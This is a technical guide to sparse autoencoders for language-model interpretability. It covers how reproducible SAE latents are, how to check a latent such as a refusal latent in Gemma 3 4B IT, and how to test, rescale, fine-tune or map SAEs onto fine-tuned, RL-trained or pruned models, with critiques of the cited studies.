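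TopK does not penalize using such a pair instead of one latent along the dominant direction, as long as the pair fits within k. An L1 penalty does, because producing (12, 0, 0) takes two values of 10 from the pair but only one value of 12 from a single aligned latent. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or content FVU.

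Users of an existing SAE can get most of this benefit without retraining. Delisle and Tan left out every latent whose decoder direction had a squared cosine similarity of 0.01 or more with the dominant direction, and ranked the rest. In the five models, this excluded 0.7% to 2.4% of live latents and raised sharing among the new top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%.

The new top latents have smaller effects. Removing one raised GPT-2's loss by an average of 0.013 nats, compared with 0.097 for the previous top latents. But the new ones were better for steering. In a test that edited five latents to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are", the success rate rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, though only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

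The problem doesn't affect every model or every ranking. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the top 50 latents already recurred at rates of 87% and 92%. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan also ranked latents by replacing each one's positive values with other positive values it normally takes, instead of with zero, and the top 50 on that ranking had a sharing rate of 83%. Across whole dictionaries, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated in every model, so the reversal is confined to the top of the list.

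### Are latents units of the model?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that instability often reflects different choices of direction within a shared space. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies neural networks trained to solve physics equations, reports a low average similarity between runs (about 0.35) and likewise describes the results as "different but equally valid decompositions".

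These positions agree that if several sets of latents describe the same plane equally well, none of them identifies the model's own units. A claim about one unstable latent is then partly a claim about the seed, which is what matters most to a user. The positions differ on how much is lost. If the subspace recurs, researchers can still learn something about the model from the latents as a group. The evidence that it recurs is good in artificial data and weaker in language models, where the subspaces overlap only partly. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

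In GPT-2, half of the latents recurred in nearly every run, and this depended on the language model having been trained. Those latents are reasonable candidates for units of the model, so the instability of others is not a reason to dismiss all latents. The recurring latents still need the tests of behaviour, because different runs can share errors such as absorption.

Most of these studies gave every run the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues warn makes latents easier to match. Delisle and Tan changed both the order and the initial weights in their main experiments and still found dictionary-wide sharing of 47% to 66%, so a fixed order is unlikely to explain most of the agreement.

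### Checking a latent with only one SAE

Suppose the refusal team has a promising latent in the layer 17 SAE for Gemma 3 4B IT and wants to know whether it would recur. Several checks are possible without training a full SAE:

1. **Look for another seed.** Gemma Scope 2 has alternative seeds for some settings at most, so the team should search the repository's file list for one with the same site, width and L0. In the first Gemma Scope, every SAE started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind. Two of its SAEs with the same width and different L0 are therefore not independent. Neither are the base and instruction-tuned versions in Gemma Scope 2, because one began as a copy of the other.
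2. **Compare widths.** The team can look for a match in the 256K SAE at the same layer. A close match with similar activations on the same text is encouraging. A missing match is harder to interpret, since feature splitting may have divided the latent into several.
3. **Measure alignment with the dominant direction.** If the squared cosine similarity is between 0.01 and 0.6, the latent may be a tile and is then unlikely to recur.
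4. **Use statistics from the single run.** These can suggest which latents are likely to recur, but can't confirm it.

For the last check, Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics: how often a latent is active, its average value when active, its contribution to reconstruction, the length of its encoder direction, its encoder bias, and "neighbour crowding", which is the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE.

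At k = 64, a classifier using all six reached an AUROC of 0.869, so it would rank a random stable latent above a random unstable one about 87% of the time. Crowding alone reached 0.816, and activation frequency alone reached 0.610. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. This surprised Lim and colleagues, who had expected every run to find isolated directions more easily.

The score may overstate how well the method works, because the test excluded latents that matched in some runs but not in others. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M also worked on GPT-2, with an AUROC of 0.772, but only after rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. The study did not include JumpReLU SAEs like those in Gemma Scope 2. The refusal team could use crowding to decide which candidate latents to examine first,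 but shouldn't reject a latent because its crowding is low.

If the second run trains only a small SAE, finding a matching latent would support the original latent. Failing to find one would be weak evidence against it, because the small SAE could easily have had too little training.

If no single latent recurs, the team can test a group. Suppose five latents in one SAE respond to refusals, and five in another SAE do too, without matching one to one. The team can compute how much their subspaces overlap, where `A5` and `B5` hold the five decoder directions as columns:

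```python
Qa = torch.linalg.qr(A5).Q
Qb = torch.linalg.qr(B5).Q
overlap = (Qa.T @ Qb).pow(2).sum() / 5
```

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random five-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of about 0.002, so an overlap of 0.6 would be strong evidence of shared structure. The team can remove each subspace from the model's activations and check whether refusals fall by a similar amount, using random subspaces of the same size as a control. If they do, the team can report that refusal depends on a subspace that both SAEs found, without claiming that any one of the ten latents is the model's refusal feature.

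## Using an SAE on a changed model or on different text

Safety researchers often have to study a model without its own SAE, such as a fine-tuned copy of Gemma 3 4B IT or a compressed version that a company has deployed. The usual shortcut is to run the original model's SAE on it. This sometimes works well, but an SAE that no longer fits the model can still output plausible latents.

### New weights, new text, or both

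If only the text changes, a token in a given context still produces the same activation, but some kinds of activation become more or less common. Legal contracts or malware requests may activate directions that the SAE's training text almost never activated, so the dictionary may have no latents for them.

If the model's weights change, the same text produces different activations. Fine-tuning can strengthen, weaken, or rotate an existing direction, or introduce a new one. It can also change the norm of the activations, which moves latents across their thresholds even when the directions stay the same.

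The model and the text often change together. For example, researchers may take an SAE trained on a base model's activations on web pages and run it on a chat model's answers. A poor score could then come from either change.

An SAE can only represent an activation with the latents it has. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new direction u, with strength 10, to some activations. The input to each latent changes by 10 times the dot product of its encoder direction with u. If no dot product exceeds 0.3, an input that was zero rises to at most 3. If the latent's threshold is 5, it stays off, and the whole new component becomes part of the reconstruction error.

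An SAE can also represent a new direction with latents that already have other labels. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for apologies, with direction (1, 0), and one for legal language, with direction (0, 1), and fine-tuning creates a new concept along (0.71, 0.71). When the new concept is present at strength 10, both latents activate at about 7.1 and the reconstruction is almost exact. FVU stays low, and an analyst relying on the labels would report that the model has become more apologetic and more legalistic. A wide SAE's decoder directions normally span the whole activation space, so any new direction will overlap with some of them.

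### The first findings, from 2024

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues published two early studies, one on changed models and one on different text. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), they found that SAEs trained on a base model usually reconstruct the chat version's activations well. The exception was the first-generation Gemma 2B.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) tested how well SAEs capture the direction that controls refusal in a chat model. SAEs trained on web text captured it poorly, while SAEs trained on conversations did better. So an SAE can pass a general reconstruction test on a chat model and still be a bad tool for studying refusal.

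### Why the training text matters

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them for whatever reduces the error most. A latent that perfectly reconstructs a concept of strength s, present on a fraction p of tokens, lowers the average squared error by at most ps². If refusals begin at one token in 2,000 in conversations and one in 2 million in web text, the maximum reduction from a refusal latent is 1,000 times larger in conversations for the same s. An SAE trained on web text may instead use its latents for some of the thousands of concepts that are more common there.

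The Qwen3-Instruct suite and most of Qwen-Scope were not trained on conversations, so they may lack latents for things that happen mainly in a model's answers. A wider SAE trained on the same text has more latents, but rare concepts are still the least likely to get one.

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from mathematics. It used SAE latents to guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The paper's usual SAE for Qwen3-1.7B-Base had 65,536 latents and was trained on educational web pages. The researchers also trained an SAE of the same size on about 43.8 million tokens of the model's own answers to maths problems. Models trained with the second SAE averaged 40.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 38.7% for models trained with the first.

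The 1.4-point gap is in the expected direction but small. About 0.6 points of it come from one extra correct answer on AIME25, which has only 30 problems but counts as much as each of the other benchmarks in the average. The result also measures how useful the latents were for training, not how well they reconstruct activations.

### Instruction tuning

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of base SAEs on an instruction-tuned model. It used diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the masked tokens over several steps, instead of writing from left to right as most language models do. The team trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on six layers of Dream-7B Base, trained another set with identical settings on Dream-7B Instruct, and then inserted both sets into the instruct model.

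Comparing the base SAE with an SAE trained on the instruct model is better than testing the base SAE alone. Some layers are hard for any SAE, so a poor score does not by itself show that the base SAE has failed to transfer. The score of the SAE trained on the instruct model shows what was achievable at that layer.

At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two sets had nearly identical reconstruction quality and delta loss. At layer 27, the deepest one, their delta losses differed. Wang and colleagues then repeated the test on 30-token answers generated by the instruct model. The base SAEs again worked about as well as those trained on the instruct model in the shallow and middle layers, but at layer 27 the base SAE raised the loss much more. They did not test the layers between 23 and 27, so transfer could start to fail anywhere in that range.

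Two details of the scoring make the shallow-layer result less certain. The explained variance calculation did not subtract the mean, which inflates any SAE's score. Also, inserting an SAE with a low L0 in Dream's early layers could lower the model's loss, an effect that was absent or much weaker in ordinary language models, so two SAEs with the same delta loss there need not be equally faithful. It is also not yet known whether left-to-right models have the same boundary, though the 2024 findings suggest that transfer is common in them too.

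### Reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed one set of latents through 600 steps of training. They rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (28 layers) for giving a correct maths answer inside a required wrapper, such as an answer tag. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, which gave 13 including the starting model. They then trained a single TopK SAE (12,288 latents, k = 32) on layer 27 activations from all 13 checkpoints and used it to encode each one.

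By the end of training, the overlap between the active latents and the original ones had fallen from 1.0 to 0.716, while FVU had risen only from 0.521 to 0.539.

The overlap is a Jaccard score, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the two sets are the same size, a score of 0.716 means they share about 83% of their latents, so about 17% of the original latents dropped out. Du and colleagues describe the score as a turnover of about 28%, which makes the change sound larger than it is.

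Overlap and FVU can change separately because overlap counts all active latents equally, while FVU depends on the size of what is missing. For example, if three latents at right angles to one another have inputs of 5, 1.01 and 1.00, an SAE that keeps the top two will keep the first and second. If training raises the third input to 1.02, the SAE will keep the first and third instead. Overlap then falls from 1 to 1/3, but the unexplained share of the activation's squared length rises only from 3.7% to 3.8%.

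Conversely, the unexplained share can rise while the active latents stay the same. For example, it rises to 16% if training leaves those three inputs unchanged but adds a component of length 2 at right angles to all of them.

Some comparisons use a list of the most active latents over a whole test set instead of the set active at each token. These lists change less because the latents that enter or leave the active set are mostly weak ones near the activation cutoff, which rarely appear on the list. A latent can also double its average strength and stay on the list. Retention on the list can therefore be high even when overlap at individual tokens is lower, and neither number can be converted into FVU.

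The small change in FVU is weak evidence about released SAEs. Du and colleagues trained their SAE on the changed checkpoints as well as the original, so it had a chance to learn any new directions, which a base SAE would not have had. Their SAE also missed more than half the variance from the start (FVU above 0.5). And they measured both scores at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun the answer on which the reward depended.

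Their comparison of layers agrees with the diffusion result. They trained a separate SAE at each of five depths and recorded the largest change in any latent's average activation:

| Layer | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

Elsewhere in the same paper, single latents at layer 27 change by as much as 0.81, and the paper does not reconcile the two scales. The pattern across layers is therefore easier to trust than the sizes of the changes. The pattern is also unsurprising, because changes in earlier layers can accumulate in the residual stream.

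Zhao and colleagues provide indirect evidence about SAEs trained only on the model before reinforcement learning. They froze their SAEs while training changed all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. For each token in an answer, they compared the active latents with those in correct and incorrect answers to the same question, then adjusted the token's reward according to which they resembled more. On Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the average maths score from 35.6% to 38.7%, compared with 36.5% when the same method used raw activations instead of latents.

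The frozen latents evidently kept some useful information as the model changed. But the method only compares answers from the same version of the model. It needs latents that distinguish one token from another, and it would still work if a latent no longer matched its original label, so an auditor who relies on the label needs stronger evidence that it still applies.

### Pruning

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, ran official Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of pruned copies of Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They compared magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, with Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products.

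The table combines their SAE scores with the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Model | Pruning | FVU | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1 million |
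| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 0.369 | 52.9 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain viable on Wanda-pruned models with up to half the weights removed. They point to Gemma 3 1B, where FVU rises from 0.011 to 0.024.

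The perplexity column undermines this. With half its weights removed by Wanda, Gemma 3 1B has a perplexity of 34,020 and can hardly predict text. The magnitude-pruned copy does worse than guessing uniformly among Gemma 3's roughly 262,000 tokens, yet the SAE still explains 92% of the variance in its activations. With 30% of the weights removed, the Wanda copy has the better FVU, but the magnitude-pruned copy has the better perplexity.

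The likely explanation is that most of the variance in these activations lies along one direction. An SAE with about 11 active latents would not normally explain 98.9% of the variance, and Delisle and Tan measured content FVUs of 0.11 to 0.36 for SAEs on this same model. If content FVU was in that range here, that direction accounted for 90% to 97% of the variance. Pruning could then distort most of the content while FVU stayed low. Borobia and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on the unpruned model, after rescaling the activations to unit variance. Even with 64 active latents, those SAEs had a much higher FVU of 0.367, which fits this explanation.

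For SAEs trained from scratch on Wanda-pruned copies of Gemma 3 1B, FVU improved as the model got worse. It fell from 0.350 with 30% of the weights removed to 0.241 with 60% removed, where the model's perplexity was above 110,000. A broken model's activations may be less varied and easier to reconstruct.

The Gemma 2 results are better evidence for reuse. Pruning 30% of the weights with Wanda raised perplexity by about a fifth and FVU from 0.267 to 0.283, so the SAE probably still fits the pruned model. At 50%, the reconstruction error was 40% larger than on the original model. But even here, the original model's perplexity of 410 is far too high for a working Gemma 2, probably because of a mismatch in context length, according to the paper. The measurement is worth repeating with a correct setup before anyone relies on it.

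Borobia and colleagues also matched SAEs trained on the original model to SAEs trained on pruned copies, and found that rarely active latents had far more matches than frequently active ones. They suggest that pruning preserves specialised concepts, and that safety-relevant latents are likely to survive if they are rare. This finding would reassure safety researchers if it held up.

Shared initialization is at least as plausible an explanation for why rare latents match. The comparisons used seed 0 as the reference, so both SAEs in a pair probably started from the same random directions. A rare latent receives few updates in training and stays near its starting point, so it will match its counterpart in the other SAE whatever the model has learned. This explanation is supported by the finding that SAEs with different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their latents, even on the same model. It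 also fits the results on the magnitude-pruned Gemma 3 1B, which performed worse than guessing: 22.5% of the rarest latents still "survived", compared with 0.1% of the most frequent. Matching latents between SAEs with different seeds would help separate the two explanations.

Their test of whether surviving latents matter more to the model's output is also flawed. They set one latent to zero but left out the SAE's error term, and that omission probably caused most of the change in the output. Surviving and non-surviving latents gave almost identical results, for example 0.695 and 0.696 in Gemma 3, but the test can't show whether the two groups differ in how much they matter.

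Quantisation, the other common way to compress a model, stores each weight with fewer bits. It changes nearly all weights slightly, whereas pruning removes some entirely, so results from pruned models are a poor guide to how well an SAE will fit a quantised one. Someone with a quantised model has to measure that fit directly.

### Reading a change through a fixed dictionary

Running one SAE on two versions of a model is a way to look for what training changed, because each latent has the same directions in both cases. The simplest method, which Du and colleagues use, is to subtract each latent's average activation in the old model from its average in the new one, then read the labels of the latents whose averages changed most.

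In their maths experiment, the latents that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters and paragraph breaks, while those that weakened responded to the people and units in the problems. They added the directions of the strengthened latents to the original model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required wrapper rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. When they ignored the wrapper, accuracy rose much less, from 27.5% to 33.3%. Adding random directions did not have the same effect. The latents had therefore captured a real part of the change, which was mostly about formatting.

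Averages at one position can miss changes that develop over time. Du and colleagues found another group of latents that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Suppressing them lowered that model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Both versions of the model activate these latents, but as the answer goes on they fade in the original model and stay active in the trained one. A comparison at the end of the prompt would not reveal this difference. Holding the latents at a fixed value in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points that training had added.

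The labels should be treated with caution, because the researchers trained the SAE on the last token of each prompt but read its latents on the tokens of the answer. The SAE's FVU of about 0.52 applies only to the last prompt token, so it doesn't show how well the SAE fits the answers.

The list of changed latents also depends on the training run and the SAE. Two reinforcement learning algorithms produced lists of most strengthened latents with an overlap of only 0.28, and lists of most weakened latents with an overlap of 0.61. Across different types of sparse SAE trained on the same activations, the directions of the most strengthened latents had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. That is above the chance level of 0.05 but far below the 0.7 that most studies require for a match.

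An SAE can reconstruct both models' activations well and still miss the difference between them. Suppose an activation is (10, 0) in the original model and (10, 1) in the tuned one, and the SAE's dictionary has only the direction (1, 0). The SAE outputs (10, 0) for both, which captures about 99% of the tuned activation's squared length but misses the change entirely.

In general, let x_A and x_B be the two models' activations on the same token, and e_A and e_B the SAE's errors on them. The change is δ = x_B − x_A, and the SAE's version of it is δ̂ = x̂_B − x̂_A. Subtracting one from the other gives:

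δ − δ̂ = e_B − e_A

Suppose both errors have an average squared length of ε, as a fraction of the total variance, and a correlation of ρ with each other. If the change has an average squared length of η on the same scale, the unexplained share of the change is:

E‖δ − δ̂‖² / E‖δ‖² = 2ε(1 − ρ) / η

With ε = 0.10 and η = 0.05, both reconstructions look good. If their errors are unrelated, the unexplained share of the change is 4, so the SAE's account of the change is much worse than assuming that nothing changed. If the errors have correlation ρ = 0.9, the share is 0.4 and the account is fairly useful. High correlations are possible because SAE errors depend systematically on the activation, and the two activations are similar. But the correlation will be lowest where the tuned model does something new, which is what an auditor cares about.

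The share is easy to measure, provided both models receive exactly the same tokens:

```python
d = x_new - x_old
d_hat = sae.decode(sae.encode(x_new)) - sae.decode(sae.encode(x_old))
missed = (d - d_hat).pow(2).sum() / d.pow(2).sum()
```

If `missed` is near or above 1, a list of the latents that changed most describes little of the real change. A low value is more encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a new direction that appears under old labels, as in the apology example. Crosscoders, which are trained on both models at once, are one way to look for directions that a fixed dictionary lacks.

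### The transfer test

Suppose the refusal team has a version of Gemma 3 4B IT that someone fine-tuned on medical conversations, and wants to keep using the layer 17 SAE. They can test it as follows:

1. Check that the tuned model works. Compare its prediction loss with the original's on ordinary text. If the loss has risen sharply, a good FVU means little.
2. Prepare two sets of text. One should resemble the SAE's training data, and the other should come from the intended use, here medical conversations with some refusals.
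3. Run identical tokens through both models. If each model writes its own answers, the text changes along with the weights. The team should therefore save answers from both models and feed all of them to both, since each model may handle its own writing differently.
4. Leave out the same tokens in every run, and compute content FVU, L0 and delta loss. Delta loss should be relative to each model's own loss without the SAE.
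5. Repeat this at several layers. The late layers are the most likely to fail, so a good result at layer 17 does not cover layer 29.
6. Compare the latents of interest token by token. For each one, record how often it is active in each model, its average value when active, and the correlation between its values in the two models.

The original model's scores are the control, because they show how well the SAE does on this text before the weights change. Without them, the team might blame fine-tuning for an error that medical text causes in any version of the model. The team should also split each set of text into random groups of documents and score the groups separately. A difference between models may be noise if it is no larger than the differences between groups.

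Suppose content FVU at one layer comes out like this:

| | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Medical conversations | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Changing only the text adds 0.04 and changing only the weights adds 0.01, so if the two effects were independent, the last cell would be about 0.30. It is actually 0.08 higher, which suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model represents medical conversations in particular. A test on general web text would have missed this change almost completely.

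The pattern of scores helps to locate the problem:

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both models score worse on the new text | The SAE's training text had too little like it | Look for an SAE trained on similar text |
| Only the tuned model scores worse | Fine-tuning changed the activations | Use an earlier layer, or adapt the SAE |
| Same FVU, higher delta loss | The SAE misses something small that the tuned model relies on | Find the tokens where the loss rises |
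| Same FVU, different L0 | Activations grew or shrank, or the model uses different latents | Compare activation lengths, then the active latents |
| Same scores, but one latent of interest behaves differently | The model uses the concept differently, or the latent now responds to something else | Read new examples across its whole range |
| FVU close to the control, `missed` near 1 | The SAE fits both models but not the change between them | Don't use it to list what training changed |

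With a TopK SAE, whose L0 is fixed, the team would compare the sizes of the latents' values instead.

Passing the test means that the SAE reconstructs the tuned model's activations about as well as the original's, but it doesn't show that earlier evidence about a particular latent still holds. A refusal detector with a cutoff of 5 may need a different cutoff if fine-tuning made refusals weaker, and its false alarm rate may have changed along with the kinds of answers the model gives. The team should repeat the checks for near misses and missed refusals on the tuned model, using newly labeled answers from that model. If they plan to steer, they should also repeat the ablation and steering tests, since a model can keep a direction after fine-tuning but stop using it.

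## Adapting or replacing an SAE that no longer fits

If the transfer test shows that an SAE no longer fits, the remedies range from rescaling it, which takes minutes, to training a new dictionary on both models at once. The quicker remedies keep the old latents and their numbering, but the old labels may no longer be right.

### Rescaling the SAE

Rescaling can help when a model's activations have grown but still point the same way. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports larger activation norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how such growth can raise L0. In this model, the strength of each direction follows a normal distribution. If a latent's threshold is two standard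 deviations above the mean, the latent is active on 2.3% of tokens. If activations grow by 20% and the threshold stays the same, it is active on 4.8%, so L0 can double even though no direction has moved.

To correct for a difference in activation scale, the user runs the same tokens through the source and target models and divides the typical activation length in the target by that in the source. The user then multiplies the SAE's biases, thresholds and any detection cutoffs by this ratio r, as when folding in a normalisation constant. The median length over ordinary tokens is a safer basis for r than the mean, because a few massive activations can dominate the mean.

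There seems to be no published test of rescaling on a changed model, but trying it takes little more than one pass over a small sample. Rescaling cannot correct directions that have rotated, so if FVU is still high afterwards, the dictionary itself needs to change.

### Fine-tuning on the target model's activations

The next option is to continue training the old SAE on activations from the target model, as McDougall and colleagues did to make their instruction-tuned SAEs. A simplified SAE with a single direction shows why this can help. Suppose the original model's activations have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it. The best dictionary uses the first direction and leaves 1 of the 10 units of variance unexplained, so its FVU is 0.1. If the strong direction is rotated by 30 degrees in the target model, the old dictionary's error rises to 1 + (9 − 1) × sin² 30°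 = 3, and its FVU rises to 0.3. Fine-tuning the SAE can turn its dictionary to the new direction and bring FVU back to 0.1.

When only the text has changed, the user can also keep the old SAE and add a second one. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains the second SAE to predict the first one's reconstruction error on text from the new domain. The old latents don't change, so their earlier tests still apply to the old text, and only the added latents need labels.

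### Five generations of training on a model's own text

Gupte, Cai and colleagues tested fine-tuned SAEs on versions of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B that had been repeatedly trained on their own output. In each of five generations, the current model produced about 5.1 million tokens, and the researchers then trained it on them. They trained a control copy on the same amount of new text from the Pile each time. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of synthetic text from that of further training.

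The synthetic text damaged the models. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

The researchers then evaluated SAEs trained on the original models, first unchanged and then after fine-tuning on each generation's activations. For Pythia, they used layer 8 of 12, with three widths and three SAE designs. For Gemma, they used layers 5, 12 and 19 of 26. To test individual latents, they ran SAEBench's sparse probing on 35 tasks with one, two or five latents, and compared the results with classifiers that used all the latents. The table gives the results relative to the control:

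| | Unchanged SAE | Fine-tuned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, reconstruction | Worse in each generation, most of all for the widest SAE | Mostly restored |
| Pythia, classifiers on a few latents | Increasingly worse, most of all with one latent | Still worse |
| Pythia, classifiers on all latents | Little or no damage | Little or no damage |
| Gemma, reconstruction | Stable at layer 5, moderately worse at 12, much worse at 19 | Nearly restored at all three layers |
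| Gemma, classifiers on a few latents | Clearest damage at layer 12, no consistent trend at 19 | Damage at layer 12 much smaller |

In Pythia, the information needed for the tasks was still there but had become less concentrated in single latents. Good reconstruction does not prevent this. Suppose one latent represents refusals with the direction (1, 0), and another represents legal language with the direction (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). In a linear autoencoder, which allows negative latent values, the reconstruction stays perfect. But the first latent now has a value of 0.71 on both refusals and legal language, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart, although a classifier that uses both latents still can.

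This example, adapted from the argument in the paper, shows only that the problem is possible. A real SAE has non-negative, sparse latents, so it can't rotate its dictionary freely. Gupte and colleagues did not train new SAEs on the later generations, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning missed good single latents or the damaged Pythia models no longer had any. Each lineage had only one training run, and a model whose perplexity has doubled has probably changed more than most fine-tuned models do.

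The result still gives users a strong reason to retest labels after adapting an SAE. The best latents for the classifiers were chosen afresh for each SAE, whereas a refusal detector relies on one latent picked earlier. That latent could have become much worse at detecting refusal, even if another has taken over its role. The team with the medical version of Gemma 3 4B IT would therefore have to retest every latent it uses after the adaptation, even if content FVU had returned to normal.

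The team can also use the study's control, which is to fine-tune a second copy of the SAE on the original model with the same text and number of steps. Latents that change in both copies do so because of the extra SAE training or the text, so they are poor evidence of what medical fine-tuning did to the model.

### A short fine-tune on the model's predictions

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only reconstruction error, so it may not lower a high delta loss if FVU is already close to the control. Apollo Research proposed end-to-end training, which also penalises differences between the model's predictions with and without the SAE's reconstruction. Training this way from the start takes a lot of compute, because every step runs the language model and passes gradients back through it.

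Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that it is enough to use the combined loss at the end of training. He trained SAEs normally on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, then switched to the combined loss for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training budget. This reduced delta loss by 20% to 50%. It matched or beat full end-to-end training in most settings and took about half the time, but did worse for the sparsest SAEs, which had 20 active latents.

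McDougall and colleagues used a version of this loss on a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs:

loss = (MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β)

α = MSE / (KL + 10⁻⁸)

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how far the model's predictions move when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The user chooses β, the relative weight of the KL term. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, and β = 1 gives Karvonen's loss. The factor α is needed because the two errors differ greatly in size, with Karvonen seeing ratios between 50 and 1,000. If MSE is 200 and KL is 0.4, α is 500. With β = 1, both terms then contribute 200, and a 1% reduction in KL counts as much as a 1% reduction in MSE.

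In code, α has to be a constant when PyTorch computes gradients:

```python
alpha = (mse / (kl + 1e-8)).detach()
loss = (mse + alpha * beta * kl) / (1 + beta)
```

Without `detach()`, the product of `alpha` and `kl` equals the MSE, so the predictions would have almost no influence on training. Karvonen used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ that fell linearly to zero. He kept the MSE term because training on KL alone made reconstruction much worse without further improving the predictions.

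A lower delta loss did not reliably bring better latents. On SAEBench, ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and RAVEL, while TopK SAEs changed less and got worse on RAVEL. In three of the four SAEs that Karvonen examined, decoder directions moved more than encoder directions, so a latent may still respond to the same text but have a different effect when used for steering. Any short fine-tune may also leave rare latents close to their old directions, even if those directions no longer fit. A latent active on one token in 100,000 will be active only about 250 times in 25 million tokens.

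Karvonen tested the method on SAEs whose source model had not changed. Using it to repair an SAE for a fine-tuned model is a reasonable extension, but should be tested separately.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* takes the opposite approach and fine-tunes the language model to suit a fixed SAE. This reduced delta loss by 30% to 55% on Gemma Scope SAEs. The method is a poor choice for an audit because the researcher would be studying a different model from the one people use.

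### Mapping an SAE from one model to another

If a suite covers a related model but not the target, the user can translate the SAE's weights. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained two affine maps between the residual streams of two models. The first turns a target activation x into an approximate source activation, Dx + p. The second turns a source activation y into an approximate target activation, Uy + q. Training minimises the errors of both maps and also penalises any difference between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model and back.

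Placing the old SAE between the two maps gives a new SAE for the target model:

W_enc′ = W_enc D

b_enc′ = W_enc p + b_enc

W_dec′ = U W_dec

b_dec′ = U b_dec + q

The transferred SAEs were better than random but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the target model, with an FVU of up to 0.42 for transfers from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. One reason is that the transferred SAE can't read or write anything outside a 2,304-dimensional subspace, because the smaller model has 2,304 dimensions and the larger one has 3,584. That limit would not apply to two versions of the same model, but Chen and colleagues tested only pairs of different sizes.

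The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. For Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than an SAE that started from random weights. For small SAEs, training the maps took more computation than it saved.

An individual direction may not transfer well. When Chen and colleagues transferred directions that make a model answer in a particular language, steering worked well for some languages and poorly for others. A refusal latent could also transfer well or poorly, so a good average score is not enough to show that it still works.

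*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) extends the idea to a space shared by several model families. It used an adapter to map each model's activations into that space, then trained one TopK SAE on 400,000 activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models. FVU was 0.132 to 0.145 on those models and 0.106 on OLMo, which had an adapter but was not used to train the SAE. These scores are measured in the shared space, so they exclude anything lost when the adapter maps activations into it. An auditor would also need the error after mapping back to the original model.

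### Training a new SAE

Training a new SAE is the best option when fine-tuning fails, but it typically takes 250 million to 5 billion tokens, according to Karvonen. Earlier findings about individual latents also don't carry over to the new SAE.

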